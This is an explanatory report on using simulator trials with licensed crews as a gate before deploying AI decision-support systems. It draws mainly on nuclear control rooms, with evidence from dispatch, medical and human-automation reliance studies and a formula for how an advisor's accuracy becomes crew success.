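# Simulator trials with real operators as a gate before deploying AI decision support

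## What is tested when an AI advisor meets a trained crew

In a simulator trial of AI decision support, trained staff work through realistic events on a simulator, with and without advice from an AI system, before that system is used in the real workplace. This report covers nuclear control rooms, process plants, air traffic control centres, cockpits and hospitals. The trial acts as a gate if its result decides whether the system may be deployed. Trials are useful because a model can be right on nearly every recorded case and still not help the people who use it.

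*Human Factors and Technical Considerations for a Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* describes a demonstration scenario that engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, wrote for a prototype. It runs roughly as follows. In a pressurised water reactor, a pipe starts to leak coolant outside the containment building. The pipe belongs to the chemical and volume control system, an auxiliary circuit that helps keep the right amount of water in the reactor's cooling loop. Alarms go off, and the crew has very little time to stop the leak before it must trip (immediately shut down) the reactor. A screen on the panel shows a probable cause, a leak in a particular line, and recommends a response. The supervisor has to decide whether to believe it, and the operators have to find the valves, close them and watch whether the water level recovers.

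The prototype is an AI advisor, a system that diagnoses, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decisions. *The Initial Development of a Computerized Operator Support System* describes its four parts: a digital alarm system, on-screen procedures, piping diagrams, and a module that recommends actions. The argument for such a system is largely that it could help a crew catch faults early. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* notes that a small leak may stay hidden until it crosses a critical threshold, and that a crew that catches the early signs can usually repair it easily.

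Argonne National Laboratory's *Diagnosis of Fast-Acting Faults* describes PRO-AID, a code that diagnoses faults from sensor readings. Its developers tried it on this same auxiliary circuit. The code samples the plant's sensors at intervals and compares their trends with the steady state. If a reading has drifted, the code uses stored information about how the components connect to infer a fault that would produce that pattern.

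An advisor can be judged by offline accuracy or by crew outcome, and people often confuse the two. Offline accuracy is how often the model is right on stored or simulated cases with no user involved. Crew outcome is what happens to the plant, the aircraft or the patient when people work with the advisor. In the leak, offline accuracy covers whether the software named the correct line, while crew outcome covers whether the crew stopped the leak before the reactor had to trip.

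Most published numbers are of the first kind. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests language models on the exam that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, uses to license reactor operators. Since the reforms that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, human candidates have had to pass a simulator exam as well as a written one (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023, *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory*). It seems reasonable to require a simulator test of the software that advises them too.

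*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) comes closer to a live plant by giving GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, 31 simultaneous measurements from a test loop. The model worked out that the loop showed zero power because the control rods were fully inserted, although electrical readings of 35.78 volts and 0.72 amperes could have suggested broken equipment. It also flagged implausible readings such as negative flow and proposed a procedure in steps of 5% with 30-second holds. The paper concludes that a language model can improve operators' decisions, but these results describe only the model's output. Models have since become far stronger, which raises their offline accuracy, but their effect on operators' decisions still has to be measured.

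### Following, rejecting and understanding the advice

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. For example, the advisor identifies the wrong line, the operators isolate it, and the leak continues while everyone believes it has stopped. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a supervisor who remembers two false alarms last month sends someone to check the pipe first, and the reactor has to trip in the meantime.

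The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that users follow, doesn't show whether a crew rejects correct advice or follows wrong advice unless the experimenter calculates it separately for each kind. Suppose 90 of an advisor's 100 recommendations are correct. One crew follows all 90 correct recommendations and none of the 10 wrong ones. Another follows 80 of the correct ones and all 10 of the wrong ones. Both have an overall acceptance rate of 90%, but the second crew has caught none of the advisor's errors. A short formula gives a crew's expected success rate from the two separate acceptance rates and the crew's own skill.

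An advisor can also change the crew's situation awareness, which is their knowledge of the system's current state, what it means and where it is heading. Three Mile Island is the standard example of losing it. The operators had alarms and warning indications but did not recognise that the reactor was losing coolant. Hall and colleagues, who blame inadequate instruments as well as human error, report that about 40% of the fuel melted before the operators restored cooling. An advisor that identified the leak might have saved the core. But after months of correct advice, operators might also check the gauges less, leaving them with little other information to rely on the first time the advisor is wrong.

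Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate it, by giving them a second task to see how much attention they have left, or by recording physiological signs such as heart rate. Designers add AI advisors to reduce workload, but an advisor can increase it by giving operators another screen to read and recommendations to check while they answer alarms. Idaho National Laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) says the main obstacle to adoption is that developers must show regulators the advisor will not distract operators.

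The Idaho team brought in operators to try its AI advisor. The operators ran a scenario on a traditional analogue board and then used the advisor's screens set into the board, while the team collected simulator logs, eye tracking data and other measures. This is the right kind of experiment, but because the advisor came second, practice alone could have made the second run look better.

### What a full-scope simulator reproduces

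A full-scope simulator reproduces the whole workplace and the behaviour of the whole system. The nuclear industry uses the term more strictly. *Deployment of a Full-Scope Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Simulator* (Boring, Persensky and Thomas, 2011) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which requires a faithful replica of one plant's control room and its operations.

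The simulator's back end calculates how heat and water move, and a model of the specific plant ties those calculations to that plant's pumps, tanks and valves. The front end is the set of panels or screens through which operators read and control the plant. When an operator closes the wrong valve, the simulation continues from there. Levels change, new alarms come in, and the crew may notice and correct its mistake or make another. The software logs plant parameters, alarms, control actions and response times, so a researcher can determine much of the crew outcome from the record instead of relying entirely on an observer's opinion.

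Cheaper substitutes each leave out part of this. A part-task simulator models only certain systems and their controls. For the leak, it might contain only the one auxiliary circuit, leaving out the alarms from the rest of the plant and the colleagues who would be busy with them. A basic principles simulator, as the Agency calls it, is a simplified plant model that teaches general ideas of operation without copying any real plant. Trials on it could test whether people understand an advisor's explanation, but hardly whether they can find the right switch in time. An intermediate type closely mimics a plant's behaviour but has different controls.

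In a written case, the reader looks at a list of readings and names a cause, and nothing gets worse while the reader thinks. A good score on written cases is therefore weak evidence of how well an advisor would help with the leak, where even a correct diagnosis ends in a reactor trip if it arrives late or the supervisor doubts it for too long.

### From stored data to full use

An advisor usually goes through several steps before entering service, starting with tests on stored data. These tests cost little and can cover thousands of cases. They show which faults the software confuses and how fragile its diagnoses are. Argonne National Laboratory used PRO-AID in this way to study how sensitive fault diagnosis is to important parameters. Because nobody acts on the output, these tests cannot show how much operators would rely on the advisor or how it would affect their workload.

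The next step is a silent trial, in which the advisor runs on live data without showing its output to users. This exposes problems that tidy records hide, such as a sensor out of service for maintenance, and gives a realistic rate of false alarms. It provides little evidence about rare events. If a fault occurs in a reactor once in ten years on average, a one-year silent trial on ten reactors would capture one case on average, with more than one chance in three of capturing none. The crew also handles every event without the advisor's help, so a silent trial can show when the advisor would have been right but not whether the crew would have followed its advice.

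A simulator trial lets experimenters choose a rare fault and repeat it with each crew. It also allows wrong-advice scenarios, in which the advisor deliberately gives a wrong recommendation, something nobody could justify in a running plant. Boring and colleagues saw the Idaho simulator as a place for proof-of-concept tests of new control-room technology before any demonstration at a working plant. Other laboratories, notably Halden in Norway, have done similar research for decades. Simulator trials have limits, because crews expect something to go wrong and a day of runs cannot show how a year of good advice affects their habit of checking it. The trials also cannot include faults that the plant model cannot compute.

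In limited use, real staff work with the advisor at one site, on one shift, or only for low-stakes decisions. Developers learn whether staff keep using it after the first week and how it fits with the paperwork and the shift handover. However, serious events are as rare as they were in the silent trial, and a wrong recommendation can now do harm. Full use also reveals differences between sites and slow effects, such as operators losing skills they no longer practise, but by then developers often learn of problems through incident reports. The main argument for placing the gate at the simulator trial is that it is the last step at which a crew can follow dangerous advice without hurting anyone.

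### AI assistants in US nuclear plants in 2026

Suppliers offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors in 2026, and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article describes integrating AI into the fleet's "operations", which here means running the company rather than working in the control room. It says the two language-model products it discusses are subject to human oversight and are kept well away from running the reactors.

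One of the two products is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian startup Atomic Canyon launched across the fleet in August. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry organisations worked with the firm to develop and validate it. Austin's slides for an NRC symposium, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), list their roles: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsors the project, the Electric Power Research Institute manages it, and the Nuclear Energy Institute contributes technically.

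World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two assistants that made up NIVA at launch. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of relevant past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and lets users ask questions about the results. Both use a family of retrieval models trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC material. Plants piloted the assistants for six months, and Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early adopters.

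The other product comes from Nuclearn, a startup with more than 65 US partners, and it searches plant records and speeds up regulatory paperwork. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* reports that the utility Southern Nuclear has its own assistant, which supplies operating experience to teams preparing maintenance work. The Diablo Canyon plant in California adopted an earlier Atomic Canyon product to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

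All of this is mostly document search, which differs from advice during operation chiefly because the user has more time to check the answer. An engineer who asks how other plants dealt with a sticking valve can read the cited report before anyone touches the valve, while the crew with the leak has no time to do so. Document search can still cause harm, for instance if it misses the only report that described a hazard and the work plan goes out without that information. But other people review the plan and have days to catch the mistake. A six-month pilot without a simulator therefore looks defensible for this kind of tool.

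The next module will come closer to giving advice during operation. Austin's slides list a troubleshooting assistant that drafts plans for degraded components or system conditions, with a milestone in the second quarter of 2026. In August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. According to the magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the assistant is expected to lead users step by step through mechanical and systems questions and suggest which equipment may have failed, with citations that engineers can check before they act. The magazine outlines a rollout from a restricted pilot at utilities to full commercial availability, with no simulator trial in between. That may be good enough for an engineer planning next week's repair. But if an operator consults the tool while a fault is developing, it is giving advice during operation, and its developers will have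 learned very little about that use from the pilot.

Nuclear Engineering International also asserts that field-testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without generating dangerous errors, but it gives no figures. The work there concentrated on indexing and managing old technical documents, so even an error-free record would be little evidence that the AI could diagnose a pump fault.

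Language models that advise operators during operation are still at the research stage. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that engineers at Argonne have joined PRO-AID to a language model. PRO-AID finds the fault, and the language model explains it and answers the operators' questions. An advisor that gathers information over several steps and converses with its users is an advisory agent. It is harder to test than a screen with a fixed recommendation, because two crews facing the same leak will ask different questions and may get different answers. A stored set of test questions may also not include what a supervisor would type during an alarm.

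## How an advisor's accuracy turns into a crew's error rate

An advisor's recommendation is either right or wrong, and the crew either follows it or relies on its own judgement. Five quantities are enough to estimate how often the crew will succeed:

- p, the advisor's accuracy
- a, the acceptance rate for right advice
- b, the acceptance rate for wrong advice
- r, the crew's unaided success rate on the cases the advisor gets right
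- w, the crew's unaided success rate on the cases the advisor gets wrong

Advice is right in a share p of cases. The crew then succeeds if it accepts the advice, or if it rejects the advice and finds the answer anyway, which gives a + (1 − a)r. In the other cases the advice is wrong, and the crew succeeds only by rejecting it and solving the problem itself, which gives (1 − b)w. The crew's success rate S is therefore

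S = p[a + (1 − a)r] + (1 − p)(1 − b)w

Without the advisor, the same crew would succeed at a rate of pr + (1 − p)w. Subtracting that from S leaves the advisor's net effect:

pa(1 − r) − (1 − p)bw

Here pa(1 − r) is the share of cases in which a crew that would have failed succeeds because of right advice, and (1 − p)bw is the share in which a crew that would have succeeded fails because of wrong advice.

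*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives a closely related formula for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. It leaves out acceptance and uses only the reader's failure rates when the software succeeds and when it fails. A trial can measure both rates directly, so this version needs fewer assumptions, but it doesn't show whether a crew failed because it followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

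The longer formula holds only if the crew carries out accepted advice correctly and if rejected advice leaves its own judgement unchanged. But operators can accept the right diagnosis and still close the wrong valve, and a crew that spends time disproving a wrong diagnosis has less time to find the right one. Strigini and colleagues warn that there is no evidence that a person given wrong advice does as well as a person given none.

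The formula also assumes that whether a crew rejects advice is unrelated to whether it would have been right on its own. This is doubtful, because people tend to reject advice they disagree with. In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who rejects right advice is wrong by definition, and the formula reduces to S = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b). One remedy is to ask people for their own decision before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and counts over-reliance only where wrong advice makes someone give up a correct answer. It adds that reliance can't be measured in cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

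### An invented example with two advisors

In this example with invented numbers, a crew working without help succeeds in 90% of all cases and in 80% of the cases the advisor gets wrong. With an advisor, it accepts 95% of right advice. Advisor A is right more often than advisor B, but its wrong recommendations are persuasive. Advisor B shows the readings behind each diagnosis, and the crew catches most of its mistakes.

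| | Advisor A | Advisor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (p) | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted (b) | 80% | 20% |
| Crew success, all cases | about 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Crew success when the advice is wrong | 16% | 64% |

For A, r is 90.5%, so S = 0.95 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.905) + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8. For B, r is 91.1%, so S = 0.90 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.911) + 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.8.

A would win a comparison on stored data, yet the crew does slightly better with B. The overall gap is well under one percentage point, so a trial would need an enormous number of runs to detect it. The gap is much larger when the advice is wrong. Crews solve 16% of those cases with A and 64% with B, compared with the 80% they would have solved alone, and a few dozen runs could show the difference between A and B.

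The two values of b are roughly the extremes that experimenters have measured. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 engineering students a diagnostic aid for a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, while 14 others worked without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Depending on the version of the aid, 36% to 50% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them to check. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified that fault. For this fault, w was about 93% and b averaged 43%, so the formula gives a success rate of 53%. In two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, b was 21% and 75%. Licensed operators might do better than students with a few hours of training, but these figures don't justify assuming that b is close to zero.

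### Shared errors, hard cases and late advice

B's advantage depends on crews being good at the cases B gets wrong, because rejecting wrong advice helps only if the crew has a good answer of its own. Often it won't, for example when a failed sensor sends the same false reading to the software and to the gauge on the panel. Suppose w is 20% instead of 80%, with unaided success still at 90% overall. The success rate with B then drops from 96.0% to 91.5%, while the rate with A drops only to 94.9%, so A becomes the better advisor. Strigini and colleagues express this overlap in difficulty as a covariance, which is positive when the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for the person.

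The crew's error rate also depends on which cases the advisor gets wrong. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers whose orders of magnitude they consider realistic. The software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the software detects them and 18% when it doesn't. For difficult cancers, those rates are 40% and 90%. If 90% of cancers are easy, readers using the software miss 18.9% overall. Reducing the software's misses on easy cancers tenfold would improve its average accuracy but lower the readers' overall miss rate only to 18.7%. The same reduction for difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%.

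The trial's result also depends on the mix of cases. In the same example, if 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same readers using the same software would have a failure rate of 23.5%. So a single success rate from a simulator does not apply to a real plant, where the mix of faults is different. The researcher has to estimate the success rate for each class of case and then weight it by how often that class occurs in service.

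Advice that arrives after the crew has acted is no better than no advice. If 30% of recommendations arrive too late, right and wrong alike, the advisor's net effect shrinks by 30%, and the crew with A succeeds in 93.7% of cases. This estimate is optimistic because late advice can also distract the crew from its current task.

### When most alarms are false

If the event is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a model that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110, or 0.7%, concerned a confirmed arrest. It detected 85.0% of the arrests and correctly raised no alert on 97.4% of the other calls.

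Those rates give about 944 true alerts (0.85 × 1,110) and about 4,370 false ones (0.026 × 167,939), so only 17.8% of the alerts were true. Plain accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a program that never raised an alert would have been right on 99.3% of calls, compared with about 97% for the model.

A simulator trial can easily hide this problem. If half the calls in a trial were arrests, 97% of the same model's alerts would be correct, and the dispatchers would learn to trust alerts that are wrong four times out of five in service. Strigini and colleagues raise the same concern about X-ray trials. Screening finds cancer in under 1% of cases, so researchers include a far higher proportion of cancers to keep the trial from taking years.

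Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell an event from its absence, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before they act. In this theory, an ideal user still weighs the other evidence, but lowers the criterion after such an alert and raises it when there is none. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to power-plant control rooms, flight decks and automated factories, where an automated monitor alerts a person who then decides.

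The Copenhagen figures show how large the shift should be. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal criterion equals the odds against an arrest. With no model, the dispatcher should act only if what the caller says is at least about 150 times as likely in an arrest as in any other call. With a model, this threshold falls to 4.6 after an alert and rises to nearly 1,000 without one. But missing an arrest is worse than sending an ambulance for nothing. If it is 50 times as bad, the criterion after an alert falls to about 0.09, and the dispatcher should act unless the caller's words are strong evidence against an arrest. The dispatcher's impression should count for less than this calculation assumes, because it is based on the same call as the model's output and so isn't independent evidence.

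### What the Copenhagen dispatchers did

Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model suspected a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, was randomly assigned to see the alert or not. Across 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those where they saw the alert and 90.5% of those where they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert came about 20 seconds earlier.

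The model detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests in stored calls and 85.0% in live use. Offline testing had closely predicted its live accuracy but did not show that dispatchers would hardly use it.

The trial is weaker evidence of failure than it may look. It included only arrests the model had caught, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those, which is r in the formula. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had used to plan the trial's size. A rough 95% interval for the alerts' effect, calculated from the published counts, runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The middle of that range would mean that the alerts helped dispatchers recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

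The main result also covers only correct advice, because the researchers excluded false alerts from it. They estimated that if dispatchers across both groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or 28 for each extra arrest, increasing ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. That seems worthwhile when the patient's heart has stopped, so under-reliance was probably the more serious problem here. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

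### Whether people and AI do better together

Laboratory experiments can measure how far people fall short of the ideal user. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, recruited 113 people at an Australian university for three experiments. Participants judged whether a speckled image contained more blue or more orange, both alone and with an aid that they knew to be right 93% of the time. Some started alone and others started with the aid. After every trial they learned whether they had been correct.

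The theory measures sensitivity as d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. If the person and the aid make independent errors and the person weighs both sources of evidence perfectly, the ideal combined sensitivity is

d′(ideal) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

The aid had a d′ of 3 and the participants, working alone, about 2, so ideal use of both judgments would give a d′ of about 3.6, or roughly 96% correct. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid every time.

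Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how people might combine their own judgement with the aid's. Participants' sensitivity came closest to a model in which people defer to the aid at random, with a probability equal to its reliability, although their pattern of yes and no answers didn't fit that model. It made no measurable difference whether participants were shown how strong the aid's evidence was. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) later reported similarly inefficient use of an aid for comparing faces. In *Leaving money on the table*, which tested 127 people in 2023, performance also fell below the ideal, and it fell furthest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If that carries over to control rooms, crews may waste the most good advice in the situations where developers expect the advisor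 to be most valuable.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In the invented example, the crew with B achieves it comfortably and the crew with A only just. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone.

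The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design. In sorting bird images, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are poor at a task are also poor at judging when to trust the AI. The formula also suggests that as p approaches 100%, people have few wrong recommendations left to catch, but each right one they reject can still turn a success into an error.

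The experiments behind this evidence were very different from a reactor crew's work. Some tested doctors, but others tested students and online workers, and about 85% of the results came from choices among fixed answers. The effects also varied enormously between experiments.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might mean that newer AI has changed the result. However, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern as before. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better of the two alone, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons bear on the second figure.

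Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, studies whose AI explained its advice showed larger gains over people working alone. These are correlations across very different studies, and an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations from a language model often agreed with its correct predictions but recovered least often from its wrong ones, although the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

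Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the papers in the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. But feedback alone can't be enough, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants received it on every trial.

If the law or safety requires a person to decide, an advisor can still pass the gate when the crew using it performs worse than the AI alone. The gate should compare that crew with the crew as it works today. Both analyses find that people do better with AI assistance than without it on average, but an average across hundreds of experiments does not guarantee that a particular advisor will help, and a conversational advisor can leave its users worse off.

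### When the user has to describe the problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. The participants were members of the public working alone, and the models dated from 2024.

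Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then discarded many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

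So with a conversational advisor, p depends on what the user types as well as on the model, and developers can measure it only with real users. The same would be true of an advisory agent in a control room if the supervisor has to describe the symptoms. An agent that reads the plant's sensors directly would avoid part of this problem. Operators know far better than a patient which details matter, although they may have only seconds to type them.

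Bean and colleagues also checked whether testing the models alone would have revealed the failure. They scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while people using it had success rates below 20%. Overall, the two measures were largely uncorrelated.

The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users, and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their scores only weakly predicted how well real users chose a course of action, and were unrelated to how well real users named conditions. Newer models would probably score higher on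 both the exam questions and the simulated conversations, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

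## Nuclear control rooms: advisors, automated procedures and whole crews

A control-room crew usually has at least three licensed members. The reactor operator looks after the reactor and its cooling loop, the turbine operator looks after the steam, the turbine and the generator, and the supervisor directs both. When something goes wrong, they work from written procedures. Typically the supervisor reads out a step, the operator responsible for that part of the plant checks the reading or moves the valve and reports back, and the supervisor moves on to the next step. Many emergency procedures start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so a crew can often make the plant safe before anyone knows exactly what has broken.

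In this routine, an advisor can name the fault, which helps the supervisor pick a procedure. It can also show live readings next to each step of the procedure and mark the branch that applies. Some systems also carry out the steps themselves, which makes them automated procedures rather than advisors. The difference matters in a trial because a crew can reject a diagnosis it doesn't believe but may not notice that an automated procedure has gone wrong.

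Someone also has to decide which crew members use the advisor. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with an automated agent. Jamieson is an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Skraaning works at the Norwegian institute behind the Halden experiments. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation. If all three crew members read the same diagnosis off the same screen, their agreement may be little better evidence than one person's opinion. If only the supervisor sees it, the operators can still offer an independent view, but they may not understand why they have to close a particular valve.

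The same tool can also affect each role differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, present data in which a handheld device's effect on people's understanding of the process varied among supervisors, reactor operators, turbine operators and field operators, who work outside the control room. A trial that tests one operator at a time could therefore fail to show that an advisor helps the supervisor but distracts everyone else.

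### Two crews try the Idaho support system

In August 2016, two crews of three licensed operators from a US utility tried Idaho National Laboratory's support system in successive weeks. The laboratory set up its full-scope simulator, which shows the control panels on large touchscreens, to match the crews' own control room. Each crew first handled a small loss of coolant to get used to the touchscreens, then dealt with a fault in the chemical and volume control system, the circuit from the leak example, on three versions of the control board. The first version copied the existing analogue board. The second replaced much of it with overview displays and touchscreens of a kind utilities could already buy. The third added the advisor, which highlighted the suspected fault on a piping diagram and guided operators through on-screen procedures containing live readings.

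The advice was rule-based, and the diagnosis was simulated, with screens that behaved as if Argonne's PRO-AID code were running. This is a sensible way to try out a design early, but the crews did not see the mistakes the real code would make.

In every version, an instrument or controller failed and stopped water from leaving the cooling loop for cleaning. On the analogue board, a temperature controller's setting drifted upwards over 100 seconds, and an interlock shut off the flow when the water became too hot. On the two digital boards, a temperature sensor read too high, jumped about and then read too low. Varying the fault kept the crews from simply recognising it, but it also means that any difference between the analogue board and the advisor could have come from the difference in faults.

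The team thought two crews were too few to produce meaningful performance figures, so it relied on interviews. An independent consultant with more than 30 years' experience led these after each scenario. Both crews said that showing live readings and recent trends inside the procedure was a significant improvement. They didn't want the procedure to act without their permission, and they wanted to see how the diagnosis worked so that they could check it. The trial also raised doubts about whether the plant's existing sensors could support a diagnosis system like PRO-AID.

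Perhaps the most useful finding came from an improvised variation in which the operators used the on-screen procedures at the control boards instead of leaving them at the supervisor's desk. This seemed like it might speed up their response, but the operators worried about a keyhole effect, where they concentrate on the procedure and stop looking at the rest of the plant. One suggestion was to let the supervisor follow their progress from the desk and keep the wider view. A test with one person at a screen would probably have missed this concern. Still, the interviews can't show whether either crew handled the fault better with the advisor, and operators can like a system that doesn't improve their performance or even harms it.

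### The lumberjack effect

The keyhole effect is one form of a more general worry that people cope worse with a failure the more they have left to the machine. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. As it rises, routine performance should improve and workload should fall, but situation awareness and performance when the automation fails should get worse. The psychologist Christopher Wickens named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

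The main evidence is Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the selection criteria. Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure. The pooled results matched the prediction on all four measures, although only some of the studies included workload data.

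In the formula for a crew's success rate, the lumberjack effect would appear as a larger gain from right advice and a larger loss from wrong advice. The loss might grow because people accept wrong advice more often, which raises b, or because they are less able to find the answer themselves after rejecting it. The net result still depends on how often the advisor is right, so the effect is not an argument against automation in general. But a trial containing only correct advice would make a highly automated system look better than it is.

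Very few of the 18 studies tested people doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning note that only four had participants other than students. Two of those tested military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic task that only partly matched their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

For these four studies, Jamieson and Skraaning list the rank correlation between the degree of automation and each measured outcome. Nearly all the correlations are zero, which they take as a sign that the lumberjack effect has little support in complex workplaces. But the method ranks two conditions as different only if the difference was statistically significant, so a zero may just mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. One of the four had six participants and another had three in each condition. These studies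 are weak evidence for the lumberjack effect among professionals and almost equally weak evidence against it.

### Eight licensed crews at Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with eight licensed crews of three on a full-scope nuclear simulator. The aid was an automated procedure, not AI, with a manual setting and three higher degrees of automation. The data came from a 2002 experiment at Halden that was originally run for a different purpose.

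Each crew worked at all four settings, with a different variant of the scenario each time. The scenario was a test of the pressure relief system lasting about half an hour, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves shut. One relief valve stuck open. The automation couldn't continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step, so the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve.

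Next, a new disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, brought the relief system into use while the same valve was still faulty. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically and the valve caused problems again. Each time, the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to keep the plant from losing coolant and cooling too fast.

| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | Result |
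| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |
| Performance after the fault | Worse | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Operators' own ratings of cooperation with the automation and of staying in the loop | No direct prediction | Worse |

The measured improvement in situation awareness was large, with a linear trend across the four settings accounting for about 30% of the relevant variation (p = 0.01). The evidence is probably weaker than that p-value suggests, because the researchers appear to have treated the 24 operators as separate cases. The overall test has 63 error degrees of freedom, whereas an analysis of eight crews would have 21. Members of a crew go through the same events and talk about them, so their answers aren't independent. The same problem affects the operators' ratings of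 the automation, although those differences were clearer.

### Did the automation fail?

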